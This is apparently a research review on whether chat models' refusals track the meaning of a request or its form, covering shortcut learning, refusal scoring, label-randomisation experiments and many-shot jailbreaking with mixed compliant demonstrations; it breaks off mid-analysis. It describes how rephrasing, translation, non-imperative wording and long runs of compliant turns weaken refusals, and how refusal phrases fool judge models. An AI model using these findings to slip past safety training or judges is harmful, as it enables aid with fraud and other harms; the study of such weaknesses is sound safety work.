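# Does model refusal depend on the form of the context or on its meaning?

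## What it would mean for refusal to depend on form

Companies build chat assistants on large language models, which are programs that predict text. These assistants sometimes refuse a request, meaning that they decline to do what the user asked. Developers want them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and answer the rest. Training can leave a model with two kinds of error. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and harmful compliance is giving the harmful help that the user asked for.

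After this training, a model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful. Or it might refuse because the request resembles the ones paired with refusals in training, with the same grammar, layout and alarming words. Both possibilities lead to the same behavior on typical requests, so a model can do well on a safety test either way. They lead to different behavior when somebody asks for something harmful in an unusual way, or for something harmless in a way that sounds harmful.

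### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of questions is plausible text.

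Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, as Lambert explains, but developers don't train the model to predict the user's words, so it learns to write responses and not requests. Preference optimization often follows, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

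Developers teach models to refuse by adding refusals to the examples the models learn to reproduce. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a simple version of this method, with 20,000 ordinary instructions and their answers, plus 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe refusal written by GPT-4o. After training, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful test requests, and a model of 1.5 billion refused more than 75%. The refusals in such data tend to look alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides them into a refusal statement, which is a stock phrase of apology or inability, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the particular request. The model learns to refuse from pairs of requests and refusals, without a definition of harm, so any internal rule that reproduces those pairs meets the training objective.

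A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separate user and assistant turns in the text a model receives. Software puts one marker before the user's message and one after it, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model writes its reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the template tokens that follow the request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. These markers are the same whatever the user asks, but because they surround every refusal in the training data, they too could become a cue for refusal.

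### The request and what comes before it

Examples in a model's input can also change its behavior without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user types "The soup was cold: negative. The waiter was kind: positive. The room was spotless:", the model will very likely continue with "positive", although nobody told it to sort reviews. Each completed example is called a demonstration and consists of a question or text and its answer or label. Demonstrations can also be earlier turns in a chat, in which a user asks and the assistant answers.

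Discussions of refusal often conflate two things called "form". Surface form means the features of a request that can change while its meaning stays fixed, such as grammar, layout and word choice. Context shape means the length, number of turns and layout of everything before the request, regardless of what it says.

Experiments on surface form keep the context constant and vary the wording of the request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Experiments on context vary the earlier turns instead. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) used a fixed pool of harmful final requests, preceded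 by N<sub>b</sub> demonstrations of the assistant complying with harmless requests and N<sub>h</sub> of it complying with harmful ones. If compliance with the final request depends only on the sum N<sub>b</sub> + N<sub>h</sub>, the model is reacting to context shape, which here means the number of times the assistant has complied. If it depends on N<sub>h</sub> alone, or on the two counts separately, the content of the earlier turns matters.

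Whether refusal depends on the wording of a request is a separate question from whether it depends on the context before the request. A model could refuse a harmful request in any grammar but comply after a hundred compliant turns, or it could keep refusing throughout a long conversation but comply when the request is phrased oddly. The well-known experiments that give demonstrations random labels concern the context, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a request's wording.

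### A working definition of understanding

"Semantic understanding" needs a definition that an experiment can test. The usable one is this: refusal follows harm when form changes, and does not follow form when harm is fixed. Let R(h, s) be the refusal rate for requests with harm h in form s. The definition asks for two things:

- R(harmful, s) − R(harmless, s) is large for every form s.
- R(h, s) − R(h, s′) is close to zero for any two forms s and s′, whether h is harmful or harmless.

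For context shape the same test applies, with s standing for the shape of the context.

The test works only if the rewording preserves the meaning. If the rewording softens a request, the model may be right to answer it, and a drop in refusals would not be a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a judge model compare every reworded request with its original.

Passing would not settle whether the model understands harm in any deeper sense, because the definition describes a pattern of behavior. People who disagree about whether a language model can understand anything could still agree on whether a given model shows the pattern. A model that fails might still represent the harm internally and not act on it. To investigate that, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They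 also look for a refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which shifting the activations makes refusal more or less likely. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to see how behavior changes.

### Three hypotheses and a table of invented numbers

A request can be harmful or harmless, and its form can be familiar or unfamiliar. A familiar form is one typical of the requests that training paired with refusals. The table below has a row for each of the four combinations, and all its refusal rates are invented.

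| Request | Refusal reads only meaning | Refusal reads only form | Refusal needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar form | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, unfamiliar form | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless, familiar form | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless, unfamiliar form | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows, plainly worded harmful requests and everyday questions, don't help distinguish the hypotheses. The simplest safety test covers only these two cases, so any of the three models would pass it.

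Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form are more informative. If the model still refuses them, form does not determine whether it refuses. If it stops refusing, refusal may depend on form alone or require both a familiar form and a harmful meaning, so a study that only rewords harmful requests cannot show that the model ignores meaning. Showing that requires harmless requests in the familiar form. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that uses the vocabulary of a violent one. A model that responds only to form would refuse it about as often as a harmful request in the same form. Researchers have measured versions of this table, mostly in work on over-refusal.

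*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal as requiring both harmful content and a grammatical form, the imperative ("write", "explain"). This joint dependence is easy to miss in averages. In the invented numbers, harm raises refusal by 90 points in the familiar form and by 0 in the unfamiliar one, an average of 45 points. The average effect of form is also 45 points. These averages alone would suggest two moderate, separate influences, when in fact each has an effect only if the other is present. The difference between the two effects of harm, (95 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 90, measures this dependence. Under both of the simpler hypotheses, it is zero.

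Real models need not match any column of the table exactly. Klerings and colleagues call the conjunction "soft". For example, refusal rates of 95, 60, 25 and 5%, going down the table, would mean that harm affects refusal more than form does, but that form still has a substantial effect. So for most models it is sensible to ask how large each effect is, and for which kinds of form.

### Why a correlation can teach a shortcut

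A model would learn to rely on form only because form and harm go together in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape instead.

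Refusal data also leave room for a model to depend on form. Klerings and colleagues examined the last sentence of each user prompt in the post-training data of three open model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Between 59% and 87% of these sentences were imperative, depending on the dataset and the training stage. The figures include harmless prompts, and if most of those are commands too, being a command does not predict refusal. But the imbalance leaves very few examples of harmful requests in other forms, so a model could extend its refusals to those requests or not, and its training loss would be about the same.

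Other cues do predict refusal. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate a request's intent from two sorts of spurious cue, template formatting and alarming words. They suggest that models come to rely on these cues because they are simple, and training picks up simple features first. Suppose an alarming word gives the right answer on 98 of 100 harmful training requests. Once the model relies on the word, its error on those 98 is close to zero, and only the other two still train it to use intent. The easy cue has used up the error signal that would have taught the model the harder one, an effect researchers call gradient starvation. Liu and colleagues support this account with a simplified mathematical model, which explains how shortcuts could arise more than it demonstrates that they do.

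Lu and colleagues describe the spread of refusal in a way that doesn't presuppose a shortcut. When training raises the probability of a refusal for a request x, it also changes that probability for another request x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x):

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much a change in the weights that affects the response to x also affects the response to x′. In this sense it measures how similar the two requests are for the model, which may differ from how similar a person would judge them to be. Refusal generalizes by meaning if K is high for requests that share a harmful purpose, and by form if K is high for requests that share words or grammar.

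### How researchers score a refusal

The oldest method is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase from a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The method takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it does not measure whether the rest of the response is harmful or even coherent, so they added a second score from a classifier of harmful content. The accuracy of phrase matching depends on the responses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends it for over-refusal, where earlier work found it close to human judgment and where a safety classifier usually reported too few refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that, on fine-tuned models, it misses refusals at a rate that varies with the model's style. Zhou and colleagues found that it missed most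 of the unsafe answers to their harmful requests.

Most recent studies use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and labels it. The judge's instructions matter a great deal because a response's content may not match its stated refusal or agreement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, score only the content delivered, with labels for full, partial and non-compliance. Their judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 responses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a written rule for the most common mismatch, counting a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance. Scales also differ. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1 to 5, while Dai and Patel count everything that isn't a refusal as compliance, including rambling or useless answers. Judges that look for harm don't solve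 this problem, since *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that they often give high harm scores to irrelevant answers.

Judge models' verdicts can also depend on form. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added refusal phrases to harmful responses without removing the harmful content. For 38% of the harmful responses, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict of WildGuard, a widely used judge, to harmless. Control sentences that expressed no refusal had almost no effect. None of the 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training data is labeled harmful, a correlation that could teach the judge to treat refusal phrases as a sign of harmlessness. Klerings and colleagues used WildGuard, as did Dai and Patel. Klerings and colleagues checked its verdicts on 120 responses by hand and agreed with 110. Nine of the ten disagreements were responses that WildGuard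 classified as a refusal and the human classified as compliance. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' result and suggests that such studies undercount harmful compliance.

The number of tries also matters, because chat models usually pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four models at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) every time.

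Some researchers therefore report the worst of several samples. Klerings and colleagues count a request as answered if the model complies in at least one of ten tries. This measure is appropriate when attackers can retry, but it can widen the gaps between forms. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. Probabilities of 5% and 20% become 40% and 89%, so a gap of 15 points grows to 49. A similar effect appears in their data for one small model, Gemma-2 2B. The gap between imperatives and the worst other form was 60 points by the ten-try measure and 24 points when the model always chose the most likely token.

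Taking the worst case across five forms raises a similar problem, because the model has five chances to fail. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by sending the original wording five times at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. In the two models they tested, none of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature 0, but there were three possible labels, and some of the changes came from an inconsistent judge. A study that compares forms needs a baseline of this kind from its own models and judge, because otherwise some of the apparent sensitivity to form may be chance.

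## Experiments that randomize the labels of examples

The best-known evidence that examples in a prompt work through their form comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels of demonstrations with random ones and found that language models still classified new texts almost as well as before. Later experiments have narrowed this finding considerably, so it is limited evidence that models pick up only the layout of their examples. It is weaker evidence still that a chat model's refusals depend on the layout of a conversation, because the study did not test refusal.

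The experiments differ in what they do to the labels. The table shows an invented prompt for sorting restaurant reviews, with five versions of the labels. In each version, the prompt gives the first four reviews with their labels, then the fifth review, which the model has to label.

| Review | Correct | Random | Identical | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. | negative | negative | negative | positive | foo |
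| The waiter was kind. | positive | negative | negative | negative | bar |
| The dessert was superb. | positive | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| The bill took an hour. | negative | positive | negative | positive | foo |
| The room was spotless. | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Random labels are sometimes right by chance, while flipped labels are consistently wrong. Arbitrary labels follow a consistent rule, but the words are unrelated to the task.

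### The random-label result

Min and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 Large and MetaICL with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They ran each model with two methods, for a total of 12 setups. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. Five of the models, including GPT-3, were base models, and the sixth, MetaICL, had extra training in doing tasks from demonstrations.

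Of the 26 datasets, 16 were for classification tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and 10 were sets of multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, and the researchers drew each random label uniformly from the possible labels. To save money and computing time, they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The loss stayed small when the researchers used hand-written templates or varied the number of demonstrations. Across different numbers of demonstrations, it was 0.8 to 1.6 points in all cases but one.

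They also made every label wrong on nine of the datasets. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Even there, demonstrations with wrong labels were significantly better than none.

### What the other parts of a demonstration contribute

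If the labels don't need to be correct, the benefit of demonstrations must come from something else about them. Min and colleagues divided demonstrations into four parts and removed each in turn. In the table, the losses for input texts and label set are relative to demonstrations with random labels.

| Part | What the researchers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of text and label | Drew labels at random from the right set | Loss of 0–5 points |
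| Kind of input text | Used random sentences from a news corpus | Loss of 3–16 points in three of four setups |
| Label set | Used random English words as labels | Loss of 5–16 points with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Format | Gave texts without labels, or labels without texts | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

Demonstrations in the right format can keep most of their benefit even when little else about them is right. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit on classification when the demonstrations were unrelated news sentences with random labels from the right set. The researchers suggest that its extra training taught it to use the simplest features of demonstrations and ignore the rest. With the channel method, MetaICL and GPT-J kept 75% to 87% of the benefit when the texts were of the right kind but the labels were random English words.

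The table shows that both the shape of the context and its content mattered, although these results are often summed up as "format matters and content doesn't". Replacing reviews with news sentences, or "positive" with a random word, changes what the context says but keeps the number of demonstrations and their layout. Each change lowered scores by up to 16 points in some setups. Only one aspect of content, whether each text had its own correct label, made little difference on average.

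### Why a model can survive random labels

Random labels are also a milder change than they sound, because in a two-class task about half of them are right. Imagine an ideal learner that makes full use of every label. It has to decide whether the labels have their usual meaning or somebody has reversed them, and it assumes that each label breaks the rule with probability ε. After r right labels and w wrong ones, its odds in favor of the usual meaning are:

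prior odds × ((1 − ε)/ε)<sup>r − w</sup>

With random labels, r and w are equal on average, so the exponent is zero and the learner keeps its prior view. With 16 flipped labels, the exponent is −16. If ε is 10%, the odds fall by a factor of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, enough to overturn almost any prior. So a small loss from random labels doesn't show that a model ignores the pairing, and flipped labels are a much better test of whether it does.

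Min and colleagues suggest that the models rely on what they learned in pretraining. On this view, the demonstrations indicate that the task is sentiment analysis, and the model already associates favorable reviews with the word "positive". The researchers expected random labels to fail on tasks whose rule the model had not already learned. If they are right, the model's correct answers come from its existing knowledge of meaning, or at least of which words go with which label.

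### Settings in which correct labels matter

The small average also hides large differences between datasets. Min and colleagues reported a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news, and named a few hate-speech datasets as further exceptions. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, made these differences their subject. They varied the percentage s of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy y:

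y = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>s

The slope β<sub>1</sub> is the number of accuracy points lost per percentage point of wrong labels. It averaged 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in Yoo and colleagues' setup. At that slope, random labels in a two-class task, which are about half wrong, would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues found. The two groups used different datasets, templates and scores, and Yoo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to wrong labels with the channel method than with the direct method.

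Individual slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest on a hate-speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. Part of such a difference can come from the mix of labels rather than from which label is paired with which example. If nine in ten posts are harmless, correct demonstrations mostly carry the harmless label, and reversing the labels makes the hateful label the common one. A model that favored the more common label would then change most of its answers. Yoo and colleagues checked this by using equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced datasets. The average slopes were still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for the other, so the mix of labels explained only part of the effect.

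They also found that the datasets with the flattest slopes were mostly ones on which the models did badly even with correct labels, and a model that is guessing can't get much worse. The original averages are affected too. Min and colleagues note that several of their direct setups did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so they put less weight on those setups. But an average that includes them makes labels look less important than they are on tasks a model can do.

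### Flipped labels and new rules

Flipping the labels in the examples shows whether a model follows the examples or the labels' usual meanings. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class, flipped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of small models changed little. But text-davinci-002, one of the large models in OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had fully adopted the reversed rule, it would have scored 9.7%, so it was following the wrong labels most of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance.

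In the largest drops among Google's PaLM base models, accuracy fell to 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing, even when every label was wrong. Yet text-davinci-002, which did follow the wrong labels, was also trained to follow instructions. Whether a chat model will follow examples that contradict the usual meaning of a label therefore depends on more than whether it had instruction training.

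Flipped labels affected a newer small model, but it did not adopt the reversed rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight demonstrations to open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Flipping the labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 92.5% to 47.4% on a sentiment dataset and from 66.8% to 53.7% on hate speech. The paper makes a stronger headline claim, that the "semantic override rate" is exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

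*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers the most useful explanation for the conflicting results. The paper distinguishes recognizing a familiar task from learning a new rule. In pure task recognition, the model's answer depends on which texts and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. The paper measures this with random labels. To measure the learning of a new rule, it replaces the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and changes which one stands for which label from prompt to prompt, so the model can learn what each one means only from the examples.

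Both tests covered 16 classification datasets and three model families. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model, given eight demonstrations, scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with model size and, in large models, with the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones.

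The gap that Min and colleagues found was small partly because of the model sizes and number of demonstrations they tested. Most of their experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Pan and colleagues found that the gap between correct and random labels grows beyond that range. Pan and colleagues also caution against reading too much into their term "learning", because a model might succeed with abstract labels by matching the pattern to a concept it already has.

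Training can also change how much a model uses the pairing of examples with labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM models further on 22 datasets after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the models had to work out the rule from the examples. On 11 new datasets without instructions or meaningful labels, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points.

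The same training made the models follow flipped labels more often, although no training example had flipped labels. When answers were scored by the flipped labels, accuracy rose by 26.5 points in the smallest model and 34.0 in the largest. Accuracy started so low, however, that the average after training was still not significantly better than guessing. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels. These results suggest that insensitivity to labels comes at least partly from the tasks a model was trained on. If a model can always solve those tasks from the instruction or the names of the labels, training does little to teach it to learn from how examples and labels are paired.

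### Identical labels

When labels are randomized, every possible answer usually still appears in the demonstrations. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight demonstrations the same label and then asked about items for which the other label was correct. For example, every demonstration might be labeled "cat" while the question describes a dog. Across six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had an equal mix of labels. These figures exclude items for which the repeated label was correct, which a model could get right by always giving that label.

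The collapse in accuracy can be abrupt. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% of the time when all eight were "cat". Liu could raise accuracy from 0% to 100% by putting a single example with the other label last, just before the question, but putting the same example first had no effect.

Mixed nonsense labels caused the same problem as homogeneous labels. When the demonstrations used words such as "foo" and "vex" as labels, four models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in its prompt as a list of permitted answers. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that the label set has a large effect with the direct method. It also explains why identical labels can do severe harm when random labels do almost none, since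 only identical labels exclude the right answer from the list.

However, random labels sometimes lowered accuracy in Liu's experiments. In a task with four possible answers, accuracy was 45% to 73% with random labels and 78% to 92% with balanced correct labels. The paper starts from Min and colleagues' result, but this part of its data fits Yoo and colleagues' result better.

Liu also looked inside two of the models. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu used the logit lens, which reads a provisional answer from each layer. The correct answer was ahead in the middle layers almost every time, whichever labels the prompt had, but with identical labels this lead disappeared by layer 14 of 16. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied attention activations at three layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with identical ones, which restored 98% of the lost probability. So a model's output can be wrong even when its middle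 layers carry information about the right answer. This also happened with balanced labels, where only 49% of Llama-3.2-1B's final answers were correct.

The main results all come from base models, and chat formatting may weaken the effect. Two instruction-tuned models had gaps of 52 to 87 points when the prompt was plain text. With their chat templates, the gap fell to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the identical labels gave the better result.

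### Correct labels that hurt, and open-ended answers

Correctly labeled examples do not always help. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, 2026) edited demonstrations to change their sentiment, for instance by adding a negation to a favorable sentence about a film, and updated the labels to match. All 32 demonstrations were therefore labeled correctly, and each came with an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. The test sentences were unedited.

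With the edited demonstrations in place of the originals, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, both in instruction-tuned or chat versions. Replacing demonstrations with neutral statements of fact caused only a mild drop, so confusion about the task does not fully explain the larger ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited examples make reversing the sentiment look like part of the rule. In other words, a model that relies on individual words will respond to "wonderful" next to "negative" much as it would to a flipped label. The largest models in the recent Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 families were almost unaffected, so the two older Llama results are a poor guide to models of that size.

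The effect of shuffling labels also depends on the type of answer. Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, shuffled labels for two models that take sound as input, so that each recording came with another recording's answer. The models got no written description of the task. Shuffling had no effect on how well they reproduced the output format, and little effect on how well they recognized a speaker's emotion, which had four possible labels. One model got worse at recognizing the speaker's gender when there were more examples, and both got clearly worse at transcribing speech.

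Piao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the range of possible answers. A handful of emotion labels can convey the task even when paired with the wrong recordings, but a wrong transcript gives little sign that the task is transcription. Min and colleagues had guessed, without testing it, that open-ended tasks might not need correct answers either. The transcription result is evidence against that guess, at least for these two models.

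### From labels to refusals

The random-label result may also apply to refusal, because earlier turns in a chat are demonstrations too. If demonstrations work through their format and the answers they show, then refusal should depend on the form of the context, and a series of turns in which the assistant complies should make compliance more likely, whatever the user asked for in those turns.

Liu's experiment supports this argument better than the random-label experiment does. In a conversation where the assistant has always complied, the "labels" are in effect identical, and refusal is not among the responses shown. But real conversations with chat models use a chat template, and with a template Liu's effect was smaller in one model and reversed in another. The argument also implies that complying with harmless requests should have the same effect as complying with harmful ones, but Dai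 and Patel found that the two were not interchangeable in any of their four models.

Taken literally, the random-label result suggests that refusal depends on meaning. Suppose the texts are requests and the labels are "refuse" and "comply". Random labels would then be earlier turns in which the assistant refuses or complies regardless of harm. If these turns had as little effect as random sentiment labels, the model would still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The difference R(harmful, s) − R(harmless, s) would stay large, as the working definition of semantic understanding requires. Anyone who cites the result as evidence that refusal is shallow has to explain why a model that disregards misleading examples in favor of what it already knows doesn't grasp meaning.

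The result isn't evidence for understanding either. A model that had only a list of favorable and unfavorable words would classify restaurant reviews fairly well, and random labels in the prompt might not change its answers. The label experiments can't distinguish such a model from one that represents the meaning, because they don't change the wording of the question.

Another problem with treating refusal as a label is that models learn the two differently. Sentiment labels are words that appear very often in pretraining, in texts that show what they mean. Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, from far fewer examples; *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used 1,000 in its simple recipe. Contrary evidence in the context might more easily override a habit learned from so few examples, or the habit might be unusually hard to override because developers trained for it directly. The experiments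 on base models can't settle this, since those models have no safety training to override. Complying also means writing an open-ended answer, which is closer to transcription than to choosing between two labels.

The original finding holds least well on the datasets closest to the subject of refusal. Hate-speech detection was among the exceptions for Min and colleagues and produced the steepest slope for Yoo and colleagues. Classifying a post as hateful differs from declining a request, and a model might do one reliably without the other. Still, these datasets are the best starting point for extrapolating from label experiments to harmful content, and the correctness of their labels often mattered a great deal.

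The experiments support the claim that, for familiar classification tasks, base models of up to about 13 billion parameters often need demonstrations mainly to indicate the task, the possible answers and the layout. Larger models, and models with suitable training, make more use of how inputs are paired with labels. A change in a model's behavior after some examples therefore doesn't prove that it learned the rule in them, and a lack of change doesn't prove that it failed to read them. The experiments don't show that meaning plays no part in the answer, or that a chat model will treat any two conversations of the same length and layout alike.

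The same design could test refusal directly. The earlier turns would contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and a coin toss would decide whether the assistant refuses each one or complies. Researchers would then measure how often the model refuses harmful final requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Both rates would move toward 50% if the model merely imitated the mix of earlier responses, but would stay far apart if it relied on what it had already learned about harm. In a second version, the assistant would consistently refuse the harmless requests and comply with the harmful ones. This is equivalent to flipping the labels, which makes it the more demanding test. None of the label experiments described here included either version.

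## Experiments that vary the earlier turns and the length of a conversation

Interest in varying the turns before a harmful request grew in 2024, when Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that hundreds of examples of an assistant answering harmful questions could lead a safety-trained model to answer another one. The effect grew predictably with the number of examples. It is now weaker in some models because developers have trained them to resist it. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) mention that Meta reported such training for Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hardly responds to the examples.

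Every example in the 2024 experiments was harmful, so each one added both a compliant turn and a harmful turn. The experiments therefore could not show which of the two a model learns from. Dai and Patel separated them by mixing harmful and harmless examples.

### Three hypotheses about mixed examples

Let P be the probability that the model complies with the final harmful request after N<sub>b</sub> demonstrations of compliance with harmless requests and N<sub>h</sub> with harmful ones. The hypotheses differ on which of these two counts affect P.

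| Hypothesis | Formula | If harmful examples replace harmless ones | If harmless examples are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | P = f(N<sub>b</sub> + N<sub>h</sub>) | No change | Same effect as adding harmful ones |
| Harmful count | P = f(N<sub>h</sub>) | Compliance rises | No change |
| Joint count | P = f(N<sub>b</sub>, N<sub>h</sub>) | Compliance can change | Compliance rises or falls |

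The total-count hypothesis is the context-shape view, in which the examples show only that the assistant complies, whatever the user asks for. The harmful-count hypothesis treats the examples as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. An assistant that answers everything and one that refuses harmful requests would both help with a recipe, so only answers to harmful requests distinguish them. The joint-count hypothesis is the most permissive because it includes the other two as special cases. Dai and Patel call the effect amplification when harmless examples raise harmful compliance, and dilution when they lower it.

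The researchers tested the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The number of demonstrations, N, was 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, and 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them were harmful. The final request came from a separate pool of 1,404 harmful requests. The researchers ran each request with two random draws of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 responses per condition. They cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters and put the harmless ones first, so the harmful ones came right before the final request.

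The main results use harmless demonstrations from general chat, but Dai and Patel repeated the first test with two other sets. One set contains harmless requests on topics close to safety, taken from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. For the other, a language model rewrote the harmful requests to ask for something harmless while keeping their general sentence structure.

### Testing whether the two kinds of example are interchangeable

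The total-count hypothesis predicts that, for a fixed N, the compliance rate is the same whatever the share of harmful examples. Dai and Patel used a chi-squared test to check whether the five rates differed by more than chance would explain. They ran six tests per model, one for each N, so they required a p-value below 0.0083. When the harmless examples were general chat, the results met this threshold at every N for Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and at four of the six for GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel therefore reject the total-count hypothesis for all four models.

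The rejection is less secure for GPT-OSS-20B. When the harmless examples were rewrites of harmful ones, its compliance did not vary significantly with the harmful share at any N. With 128 examples, the p-value was about 7 × 10<sup>−34</sup> for general chat and 0.23 for the rewrites. Dai and Patel attribute this to the model's resistance to examples of any kind, but that doesn't explain why general chat made such a clear difference. The length or style of the chat examples may explain that difference better than their harmlessness.

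In the other three models, the rewrites strengthen the evidence. With 16 or more examples, they gave larger chi-squared statistics than general chat did. The compared conversations had the same number of turns, similar lengths and similar sentences, and differed mainly in whether the earlier requests were harmful. A model could still produce this result by reacting to alarming words in the earlier turns. The OR-Bench examples make that less likely, because they stay close to safety topics and the difference was still significant in all three models with eight or more examples.

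A test on thousands of responses can detect tiny differences, so the size of the effect matters too. Llama complied with 33.8% of the harmful requests when there were no examples. With 64 examples, it complied with about 23% if a quarter of the examples were harmful, 41% if half were, and 51% if three quarters were, even though all 64 turns were compliant in each case.

### What harmless examples add

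Dai and Patel then tested whether harmless examples matter at all. They fixed N<sub>h</sub> at 8, 16 or 32, varied N<sub>b</sub>, and fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 responses per model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log(N<sub>h</sub> + 1) + β<sub>2</sub> log(N<sub>b</sub> + 1)

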